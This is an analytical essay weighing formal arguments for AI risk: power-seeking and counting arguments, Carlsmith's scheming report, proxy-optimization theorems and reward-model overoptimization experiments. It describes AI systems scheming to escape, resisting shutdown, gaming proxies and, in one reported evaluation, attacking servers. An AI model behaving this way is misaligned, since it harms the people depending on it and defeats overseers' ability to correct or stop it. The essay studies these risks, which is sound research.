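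Krakovna and Kramar also make the important assumption that no reward is negative. If the three rewards are −1, −0.8 and −0.5, every extra step lowers the total reward, and at γ = 0.9 switching off is best in all six relabelings. Developers who want an agent to finish quickly often penalize it for each step. The paper lists this assumption, along with the random choice of goal and the complete break from the training states, as simplifications for future work to relax.

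The assumption of a random choice is the hardest to accept. If training had assigned rewards to CoinRun's unseen levels at random, the agent might have headed for any spot on the screen. Instead it ran competently to the end of the level, which was the wrong goal but a simple one, closely related to what it had practiced.

### What reward does to a network

Turner had already come to doubt that training turns its reward into the system's goal. In a 2022 essay titled *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward should be understood by its effect on the network. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the network takes an action, the training program scores it, and the program then changes the network's weights by

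(learning rate) × (reward) × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely).

The reward therefore determines how strongly the program reinforces whatever computation led to the action. In CoinRun, the same reward would reinforce "approach the coin" and "run to the right". Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward or to try to get more of it. Common algorithms replace the raw reward with a more refined quantity, typically how much better the action did than expected, but they don't require this either.

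In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this problem and say they use "reward function" somewhat loosely to describe a trained agent's goals. Turner later judged that the 2021 paper made this mistake to a much greater degree. He still liked the mathematics of both papers but came to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. He thought the 2022 paper was more likely to apply to realistic agents.

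By March 2024 his criticism was much broader. He wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he believed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. He listed his own two papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments. He thought such arguments gave essentially no evidence that a language model trained on text and then lightly adjusted using human feedback would start scheming against people.

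Turner explicitly excluded from his argument systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, and he still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. His account of reward also fits some algorithms better than others. DreamerV3, for example, learns a model of its environment and trains its behavior on the rewards that model predicts. A system that also chose its actions by planning for predicted reward would be much closer to the agents in the theorems.

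### Counting functions and counting goals

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), published a week before Turner's criticism, is the most detailed attack on counting arguments. It responds to a report by Carlsmith on *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while planning to escape and gain power. Carlsmith argued that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, there are more possible schemers, which is some reason to expect training to produce one.

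The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect to draw an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Krakovna and Kramar make a prediction of this kind by assuming that the goal is chosen at random, so Belrose and Pope's criticism of Carlsmith also applies to them.

Belrose and Pope give a parallel argument with a false conclusion. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in adding two four-digit numbers. A function that gets all 992 right can give any answers to the rest. Since there are 19,999 possible sums, a function chosen at random from these would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting each new problem right. By this counting argument, the network should fail on almost every problem outside its training set, but it learned to add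 numbers it hadn't seen.

Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues as evidence that neural networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks that fit their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. The weights of these networks were often very similar to those of the good ones, yet ordinary training still produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples. Training is evidently much more likely to reach some solutions than others that fit the data equally well, and counting the solutions doesn't show which ones are more likely.

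This is a serious problem for Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, but it doesn't show that a system's goals will be the ones people intended. The CoinRun agent also generalized, but to a goal people hadn't intended. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, a critic of counting arguments pointed out that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange goals would also have fit those episodes. Thorstad similarly expects such errors to become rarer as systems train in a wider range of situations.

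Defenders of counting replied that they would weight each goal by its simplicity, or by whatever else training favors, and had never meant to count all goals equally. They expected most of the weight to fall on goals people don't want. The critic questioned what the counting still contributed. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet a guess near 0.6 is very likely to be close. Weighted counting is legitimate, but its conclusion depends on the weights, and nobody in the exchange could derive them from an account of how networks learn.

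Another reply concerned systems much more capable than the CoinRun agent. If a system understands that it is in training and has a long-term goal, giving the right answers may serve that goal whatever it is. Training could then fail to distinguish a harmless goal from a dangerous one, even with a very wide range of examples. The commenter who made this argument accepted that a counting argument gives negligible evidence of danger unless there are other reasons to think such strategic behavior is a real possibility. The reply therefore assumes that training has produced a system that plans for distant outcomes and knows how to protect its plans.

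Belrose and Pope doubt that too. They prefer to treat a goal as a summary of a system's behavior rather than a separate internal part that causes the behavior. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many surgery plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the planner searched more plans, it would be more likely to find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as a plan in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital into canceling surgery. The example works for this planner because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans, but it doesn't show what happens when training rewards the results of long plans.

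Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting a bad argument for scheming does not justify so low a number. They also briefly gave reasons why training might disfavor scheming. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer must change its behavior sharply when it sees a chance to escape. Such reasons would need to be very strong to support an estimate of 0.1%.

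### One goal or many habits

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the language model developer Anthropic, criticized what he called a hidden assumption in the argument for power-seeking, that a model must be focused on "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by calculating consequences. He wrote that Anthropic's research had found models to be more complicated than this. They learn a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they train on, and later training seems mostly to select among these personas. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out the steps from the goal.

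This criticism is more serious for the theorems than the complaint about random goals. Krakovna and Kramar represent whatever the agent learned as a single reward function before they start counting reward functions. A system that behaves like a careful assistant in one conversation and a reckless one in another might not fit any simple reward function well enough for the count to predict anything.

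A participant in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* objected that Amodei was wrong to call single-mindedness a hidden assumption, because people have argued for it as a conclusion. An agent may value several aims, but if the benefits of spending resources on them level off at different rates, it will spend almost everything on the aim whose benefits level off most slowly. Suppose x units of resources spent on one aim are worth 1 − e^(−x), and y units spent on another are worth 1 − 1/(1 + y). An agent with 1,000 units does best by spending about 14 on the first and 986 on the second, so it behaves almost as if it had one goal even though it values both. The calculation is correct for a utility maximizer, but Amodei was questioning whether trained models are utility maximizers.

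Amodei still considers it plausible that some of the strange behaviors that emerge in training will be persistent and destructive, and that they could become catastrophic in a capable enough model. A model might imitate rebellious AIs in science fiction or acquire a power-hungry personality. The theorems would not explain such a model's behavior, because it could be dangerous without having worked out that power is useful for its goals.

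### What each side would have to show

Amodei also describes the argument he rejects, in which developers train a model on many long tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and gaining power helps in many of the training environments. The model may generalize this lesson and apply it outside training. Turner's account of reward is compatible with this argument, because reward can reinforce a habit of gaining power whether or not the network pursues reward as a goal.

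Training on longer tasks could favor preventing interruptions much more strongly. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of being interrupted at each step, gets no reward if interrupted, and can prevent interruptions. On a five-step task, a policy that prevents them earns the reward about 5% more often than one that doesn't. On a hundred-step task, it earns the reward about 2.7 times as often, because the other policy finishes only 37% of the time. But this happens only if the training environment lets the system prevent interruptions and the developers don't penalize it for doing so.

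Other defenders think the details of training matter less, because the theorems describe incentives that exist whatever is going on inside a system. Some add that an AI with no tendency to pursue such means would be too weak for the most ambitious work, and that someone else could build a stronger one without that limit.

The first part of this reply is right, but an incentive predicts behavior only if something in the system responds to it. A programming model could follow the argument that taking over a data center would help it finish the code, and still just write the code, because training shaped it to write code, not to maximize the chance that the code exists. The claim about stronger rivals would need evidence, which neither theorem provides, that such shaping limits what a system can do and that developers would give up that shaping for more capability.

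To use the theorems as predictions, defenders would have to show that training on long tasks gives systems fairly stable goals about outcomes, and that these goals carry over to new situations. They would also need to replace the assumption that goals are drawn at random with evidence about which goals training favors.

Good performance on new examples of a familiar task is evidence against the random-draw assumption, but the network that was right on 98.5% of new examples still got 1.5% wrong, and a rare failure might be enough for a loss of control. Critics would have to show that the habits they describe persist after heavy training on long tasks and when a system has a real opportunity to avoid shutdown, and evidence from models that mostly answer questions can't establish this.

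Researchers could test both views by training copies of the same model on tasks of increasing length, with no shutdown situations in the training. If resistance to shutdown rose with task length, that would support the defenders. They could then require the system to accept shutdown in a few percent of training episodes, as in the CoinRun remedy, and check whether it also accepted kinds of shutdown it had never seen.

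## The model in which an incomplete proxy ruins what it leaves out

Applying the power-seeking theorems to a trained system requires knowing which goals training produces. The proxy model avoids this problem by assuming that a designer writes the machine's goal and that the machine pursues exactly that goal. What the goal includes is correct, but it omits something that people care about.

Stuart Russell had described the danger informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He considered a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only some of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) gives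 a set of conditions under which optimization pushes the omitted variables to extremes.

### Attributes, a constraint and a proxy

The state of the world in this model is a list of L *attributes*, each a measurable feature that people care about. People have a true utility function U that rises with every attribute. A constraint function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C at or below zero are possible, so people can't have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

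People can change this world only through a robot. They give the robot a *proxy*, a utility function that depends on J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L, and increases when any of those J attributes increases. The proxy is the robot's only connection to what people want. The robot then changes the world gradually, by any route through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. If the proxy has no maximum, it rises without limit.

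Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website's recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers use a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement quality.

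Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a true utility of 16. The system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes in its proxy. If it keeps the two attributes in each pair equal, true utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run of the example, true utility ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

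### What the theorems prove

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state as the robot acts, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. If the final state left some unmentioned attribute above its floor, the robot could lower that attribute slightly without changing the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention. This would raise the proxy, so the state wasn't final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad.

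Theorem 2 concerns how bad the outcome can get. Its condition, which ignores the floors, is that for every level u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and that people rate at u or higher must be *compact*. Because U and C are continuous, this means the set must be bounded. A change that continues far enough in any direction must lead to a state that either violates the constraint or is worse than u.

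Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the following result. For any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough, optimizing the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to that level or below, whatever route the robot takes.

The paper also describes a common way for the condition to hold. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the amount of utility that people gain when a small amount of resources goes to it, or formally

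(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the attribute's value. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks to zero. Utility and the constraint must also both be sums with a separate term for each attribute, and every extra unit of an attribute must use up at least some minimum amount of resources. Sensitivity falls when people care less about each additional unit, or when each additional unit takes more resources than the last. The recommendation example relies on the rising use of resources, since its utility is a plain sum.

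But that example can't produce an unlimited loss. Squaring means that diversity uses the fewest resources at zero, so the system gains nothing by pushing it lower. The theorem instead assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources.

### A world with two attributes

A smaller example makes it easier to change one assumption at a time. Let there be two attributes, x and y, with x + y at most 10, and let true utility be

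U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y).

Utility is always negative and rises toward zero as x and y grow, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The world starts at (1, 1), where U is −0.74. The best possible state is (5, 5), where U is −0.013.

Suppose the proxy is x alone. The world starts with 8 unused units, and a robot that spends those on x first reaches (9, 1), where true utility has risen to −0.37. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. True utility drops below its starting level once y is below about 0.31, and how much further it falls depends on the floor on y.

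| Version of the example | Where maximizing x ends | True utility at the start | True utility at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0 | (10, 0) | −0.74 | −1.00 |
| Floor of 0.5 | (9.5, 0.5) | −0.74 | −0.61 |
| Floor of −3 | (13, −3) | −0.74 | −20.1 |
| Floor of −3, but the robot stops once it has used the spare units | (9, 1) | −0.74 | −0.37 |
| Floor of −3, but x and y each have their own limit of 5 | (5, 1) | −0.74 | −0.37 |
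| Floor of −3, but true utility is x + 0.5y | (13, −3) | 1.5 | 11.5 |

With a floor of 0.5, people end up better off than they started, even though the robot ignores half of what they care about. With a floor of −3 they end up far worse off, and with a floor of −7 true utility would be about −1,100. The loss in Theorem 2 is unlimited in the sense that lowering the floor can make it arbitrarily large, although it is finite for any given floor.

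When the two attributes have separate limits, the robot gains nothing by lowering y, so it has no reason to do so.

In the last row, returns don't diminish. Moving a unit from y to x gains 1 and loses 0.5, however much of each there is, so people would want the robot to drive y to its floor, and a lower floor makes them better off. The compactness condition fails here because people can keep gaining forever by trading y for x.

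Even when the condition fails, some incomplete proxies are still unsafe, so the designers have to know which attribute matters more. If they had chosen y as the proxy in this world, a floor of −3 would lead to (−3, 13), with a true utility of 3.5, which is better than the start. With a floor below −7, the result would be worse than the start, and the loss would again grow without limit as the floor dropped.

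### Whether the conclusion is built in

NeurIPS published the referees' comments on *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). One referee restated the results in ordinary prose, with Theorem 2 becoming roughly the claim that going arbitrarily far must ruin utility unless it is possible to go arbitrarily far without ruining it. The referee thought the results depended heavily on the assumptions about everything rising with each attribute, and worried that a casual reader would read too much into them. Another referee found it obvious that a utility function with missing attributes could lead to large losses.

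The first of these referees rated the paper moderately below acceptance, then raised the score to 7 after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed to simplify the presentation. The NeurIPS summary review acknowledged doubts about whether the results applied to real systems, but recommended the paper partly because it formalized "accepted lore".

The charge is mostly right. In the table, the harm depends on diminishing returns, a shared constraint, unlimited optimization and a low floor, and changing any one of them prevents it. The proofs add little that a careful reader couldn't have worked out from these assumptions. Still, diminishing returns and shared constraints are ordinary assumptions in economics, and nobody adopts them to reach a conclusion about AI. Unlimited optimization and very low floors are much less ordinary, and they determine whether leaving something out is a nuisance or a disaster,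 so most of the argument should be about them.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth also objects to the compactness condition, for two reasons. First, the condition doesn't show that optimizing a proxy will make things worse, because the real floor may be high enough to rescue people, as the floor of 0.5 is here. Second, it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. It seems strange that a proxy couldn't fail badly just because there is a limit to how bad things can get.

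The two-attribute example illustrates the second objection. Replacing U with U/(1 − U) keeps every state in the same order but prevents utility from falling below −1. The starting state is then worth −0.42, and the outcome with a floor of −3 is worth −0.95. People are as badly off as before and would reject the robot's work just as firmly, but the compactness condition fails and Theorem 2 no longer implies an unlimited loss. Whether a loss is unlimited therefore depends partly on the scale used for utility, which the ranking of states doesn't determine.

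Neth proposes two replacement conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every state that is best for people, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance.** Some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today.

Given Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that the proxy's final state is not the best one, and Actual Balance implies that this state is worse than leaving the world alone. Minimal Balance holds in the first three rows of the table because (5, 5) is best in all of them. Actual Balance holds with floors of 0 and −3 but fails with a floor of 0.5, the only one of those three rows where the robot leaves people better off. With utility x + 0.5y, both conditions fail.

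Actual Balance is the more useful of these conditions for judging a real proposal because people can argue about it case by case. For example, members of a university department that rewards publication counts can ask whether any number of papers would make up for a complete lack of significance. But the condition assumes nearly the whole conclusion. Under Theorem 1, the robot pushes every unmentioned attribute to its minimum, and Actual Balance adds only that this would be worse than the present.

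### Which assumptions hold in the world

Scarcity is the easiest assumption to accept. Attention, land, energy and working time all have competing uses, and economic growth alone does not remove the problem. If the limit in the two-attribute example rises from 10 to 20, a robot that maximizes x uses all the new resources for x and still drives y to its floor. Diminishing returns are also plausible for most things people value, although if a designer leaves out something minor, the true utility may be more like x + 0.5y.

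Floors are harder to judge because they depend on how much the machine controls. A recommendation system acts on people only through a screen, which probably limits how far it can lower their well-being. If the same proxy directed a system that ran farms and power stations, the floor would be much lower. The model takes floors as given, so it gives no reason to think a machine could reach a catastrophic one.

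Competition can protect an unmentioned attribute if the proxy depends on it. Suppose a site can't keep more than three units of watch time (x) for each unit of well-being (y), because unhappy users leave for a rival. A robot that maximizes x then stops at (7.5, 2.5), where true utility is −0.08. This example departs from the model, in which raising one attribute never makes room for more of another. It resembles Cowen's expectation that people will keep the AIs that please them. But competition protects only attributes that customers notice and can act on. It can also make things worse. If advertisers pay for watch time alone, a site that protects well-being may lose to one that doesn't.

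A law that requires y to be at least 1 works like a higher floor. The robot stops at (9, 1), where true utility is −0.37. But a regulator has to measure y to enforce the law, and the designers may have left y out because they couldn't measure it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare their robot to a party to an incomplete contract. Contracts between people also omit things, either by mistake or because the omitted terms would be hard to draft or enforce. Yet people routinely work under incomplete contracts without ruining their employers, presumably because they have some idea of what the employer meant, and because courts, reputation and conscience fill in part of what the contract leaves out. The robot in the model has none of these. A language model that has learned a great deal about what people usually mean might have something like the employee's understanding of what was meant, in which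 case a robot that knows only its proxy would represent it poorly.

One referee objected that the model assumes a machine capable of arbitrary tasks, while real systems had specific tasks and engineers tested them. That description of real systems was more accurate in 2020 than it is now. The model also assumes that the machine maximizes its proxy, but a trained system does not necessarily maximize its reward.

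Even a system that pursues its proxy may stop well short of the maximum. Both theorems describe the long run, and neither determines how long it takes for true utility to start falling. Partial optimization can help, as it does in the example until y begins to fall. Experiments with language models have measured a similar rise and fall.

A quantilizer, which chooses at random among good options, also optimizes only partially. With a floor of 0, eleven whole-number states use all 10 units. A quantilizer that picks at random from the three of these with the highest x gets an average true utility of −0.50, which is better than the start, while a maximizer gets −1.00. With a floor of −3, the same rule averages about −10, so it no longer provides enough restraint.

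Much recent writing on this subject uses the name *Goodhart's law* for the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers need a principled limit on how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI. But according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, so not every proxy becomes harmful and stronger optimization does not always make the real target worse. The two-attribute example supports this view, since the same proxy is harmless in some rows of the table and ruinous in another.

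### Keeping everything else as it was

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the model can prevent the loss. For these proofs they keep the compactness condition and assume that each extra unit of an attribute is no more valuable and no easier to produce than the last (formally, U is concave and C is convex).

The simpler remedy is to forbid the robot to affect anything its proxy doesn't mention. The designers also have to make the proxy agree with true utility when the unmentioned attributes stay at their present values, so that any rise in the proxy is a rise in true utility. In the two-attribute example, y stays at 1, x rises to 9 and true utility improves from −0.74 to −0.37, which is still well short of the −0.013 that was possible.

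The proof is easy, but the remedy is hard to carry out because the robot has to hold constant a presumably large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it. One of the NeurIPS referees pointed out that people may not want these attributes to stay constant. If the environment contains a growing tree and the proxy omits the tree's height, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back. The remedy therefore suits a world in which only the robot's actions change anything. A better version would compare the world with how it would have developed without the robot, but the robot would then need to know what would have happened.

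### Changing the proxy along the way

The other remedy lets people look at the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This isn't enough by itself, because between two checks the robot could destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy. If people want a guarantee against the worst case, their best plan is to switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing.

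Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only when it needs the freed resources to raise the proxy. They prove that people can then choose a proxy that is safe for small changes by including the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the present state, which are roughly the ones people currently care about most. Near that state, any efficient increase in the proxy also increases true utility, because resources move from attributes that matter less to attributes that matter more. People can repeat the process from the new state, as long as the robot doesn't move too far between checks.

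In the two-attribute example, suppose the robot has reached (9, 1). The sensitivity of y there is e^(−1), or about 0.37, and that of x is about 0.0001, so people change the proxy to y. If the robot moves one unit between checks, it passes through (8, 2), (7, 3) and (6, 4), and true utility rises from −0.37 to −0.14, −0.05 and −0.02. At (5, 5) the sensitivities are equal, and people switch the robot off. But if the robot could move ten units between checks, and the floor were −3, it would keep increasing y after this stopped helping and reach (−1, 11), where true utility is −2.7.

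The guarantee can also fail before people reach the best state. Suppose a third attribute, z, has the same kind of returns, the three can add up to at most 15, and the starting state is (1, 1, 13). People would like to move resources from z to x and y. If the proxy can mention only one attribute, they might choose x, but the robot could then take resources from y instead of z and make things worse. In general, the method stops working when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

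Combining the remedies solves this. At each step, the proxy includes only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot holds everything else constant. In the example, the robot first trades z for x, reaching (7, 1, 7), and then trades z for y, reaching (7, 4, 4). Next it trades x for one of the other two, and so on toward (5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible outcome, but it needs the assumptions of both remedies.

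It also requires people to know the slopes of their own utility function and of the constraint, so that they can find the most sensitive attributes. The same referee remarked that if people knew their true utility function, they could simply give it to the robot. Neth similarly objects that people must in principle be able to measure every attribute, since the proxy has to mention different ones at different times, but they used a proxy because they couldn't measure them all.

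The referee also complained that the submitted paper claimed to have found a situation where interaction was necessary, although the proofs showed only that interaction was sufficient. A later version describes a situation where "some degree of interactivity is desirable".

Neth suggests a less demanding version that he calls "chill optimization". People construct the best proxy they can, let the machine optimize it, and stop it as soon as things seem to be getting worse. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much or which attributes are responsible. But they lose any guarantee of reaching the best state, and they may end up slightly worse off than they started, because true utility could fall from the first step.

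This is sensible advice for a government that notices a policy target going wrong. It is less reliable when the harm is delayed, or when something else, such as a natural disaster, is making things worse at the same time. Like every version of this remedy, it also requires that the machine not resist being corrected or switched off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this requirement, but their robot can't resist, because the model includes no action that would block a new proxy. The power-seeking theorems address resistance in a different model.

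### When the proxy mentions every attribute

The theorems about incomplete proxies don't show that a complete list of attributes would be safe. Neth pointed out that a proxy could include everything and still be too simple, for instance by adding up attributes without the right weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines such a *tradeoff proxy*, which rises with every attribute that people care about but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate.

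A tradeoff proxy provides some protection, because it prevents waste. If a robot maximizes it, the world ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. But some of those states may be terrible.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy *η-catastrophic* if sufficiently strong optimization always brings expected true utility to η or below. They prove that, when the set of possible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. In the proof, they construct a proxy that rises with every attribute and has its maximum at that state.

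In the two-attribute example with a floor of 0, the frontier runs from (0, 10) to (10, 0), and the lowest true utility on it is −1.00, at the two ends. The proxy 100x + y includes both attributes, but a robot that maximizes it goes to (10, 0), just as it would if the proxy left out y. Cross and colleagues' own example is an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that increase with both would lead it to make as many meals as possible from the cheapest ingredients, leaving customers with no satisfaction.

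"Catastrophic" is a technical label here, and η need not be low. If true utility is x + 0.5y and the floor is 0, the worst state on the frontier is (0, 10), which is worth 5. The proxy x + 2y leads there, so it is 5-catastrophic, even though people gained from a starting value of 1.5. For a proxy to lead to the worst of all possible states, the set of possible states needs an unusual shape. It must contain a state that, compared with every other state, is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one. No state in the two-attribute example meets this condition, since even (10, 0) is no worse than (0, 0) on either attribute. Cross and colleagues admit that such shapes are "not terribly natural".

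The paper also considers proxies that agree with human judgment almost everywhere, without dividing the world into attributes. If the world has a finite number of states and people consider none of them perfect, a proxy that misjudges a single state can be as bad as possible, because that state may be the worst one and the proxy may rate it highest. In the paper's railroad example, an AI controls two switches, which gives four combinations, and rates three of them correctly. The fourth makes two trains crash, and the AI gives it a perfect score. With twenty switches there would be more than a million combinations, and one wrong rating could still lead the AI to cause a crash.

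When the states form a continuum, such a proxy exists no matter how strict the test is. It can match true utility very closely except for a narrow spike at the worst state, where it reaches its maximum. A sufficiently powerful optimizer will find the spike, although a random test would almost certainly miss it.

All of these results show that bad proxies exist, but they don't show that anyone is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say this explicitly and describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy, and the arguments that count goals lack the same information. Cross and colleagues prefer building systems that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, to relying only on tests before deployment.

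The shape of a proxy can matter far more than its weights. Suppose the designers know that both attributes have diminishing returns but give y only a hundredth of its proper weight, so the proxy is −e^(−x) − 0.01e^(−y). A robot that maximizes it ends near (7.3, 2.7), where true utility is −0.07, much better than at the start and not far from the best possible −0.013. The designers would have to underweight y by a factor of about 22,000 before the robot drove y to its floor of 0. The proxy 100x + y also underweights y by a factor of a hundred, but the robot drives y to 0 because this proxy ignores diminishing returns.

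## What experiments and incidents show about trained systems

Hadshar's October 2023 review, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, drew on published research, a new database of examples and interviews with six researchers, none of them skeptics. The evidence Hadshar judged strong concerned specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly specified objective. In a well-known case, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The agent drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Most of the clear examples came from toy environments like this one, but a few deployed systems had done real harm. One healthcare screening system used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how sick they were. Because unequal access to care meant less was spent on Black patients, the system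 rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

The evidence for the rest of the case was weaker. Examples of a system learning the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent, all came from demonstrations, and nobody could check whether such a system had learned a goal or only a habit that looked like one. Hadshar knew of no convincing example of an AI system seeking power in the real world. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, language models had given answers expressing a willingness to seek power or resources, but they might have done so only because their training text contained similar statements. Hadshar called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

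Hadshar's statement that no public example exists is now hard to maintain. Researchers now often put a model in a working computer environment and record what it does, instead of asking what it would do. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents also attacked another company's servers during an evaluation. It is less clear how well this newer evidence fits the theorems.

### Optimizing a learned proxy

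In the model where optimizing an incomplete proxy ruins what the proxy leaves out, true utility can rise at first and then fall as optimization continues. The best-known measurement of this pattern comes from language models. Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgment, and checking it against people at every stage would require an enormous number of comparisons.

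In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold score as well.

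They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores adjust the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. If d is the square root of that divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward R, measured from the starting point:

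- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β reflects how fast further optimization undoes the gain. Both depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold reward fell.

The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 to show what the best-of-n formula implies.

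| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 1.56 | 1.07 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Best-of-n sampling moves away from the original model so slowly that erasing the whole gain in this example would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on results for up to 1,000 answers and then successfully tested it at 60,000. Reinforcement learning can go much farther, because the distance d from the original model grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. There, the fitted gold reward returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Beyond that, the formula predicts losses without limit, an extrapolation that no experiment can confirm.

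Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily lower the true score. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score, however strong the optimization. Since the gold reward did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that something other than such noise was probably responsible. They mainly suspected that optimization pushes answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may continue to reward length after it has stopped helping.

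They noted that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy environments had produced very similar curves. The curves do resemble each other, but their causes are only partly the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model depends on competition for resources, while the proxy in the experiment scores unfamiliar answers incorrectly. The experiment is closer to the proxies of Cross and colleagues that agree with human judgment almost everywhere but fail on the cases that optimization will select.

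The experiment also has a counterpart to the remedy in which people replace the robot's proxy at intervals. Gao and colleagues calculated, without running the experiment, what would happen if developers collected fresh labels and retrained the proxy in k rounds. If α and β stayed the same each time, the reinforcement learning formula would become

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which puts the peak k times farther out. They expected this to stop working once the rounds became too short.

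Gao and colleagues' results covered only one source of error, because a gold model can't capture the mistakes that human raters make about their own wishes. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might break down for models that could. Using a larger language model did not make things worse in their experiment, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence. But in a 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues, which Hadshar cites, more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones when the reward was wrong, and sometimes did so very suddenly.

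### Whether the fall persists in newer models

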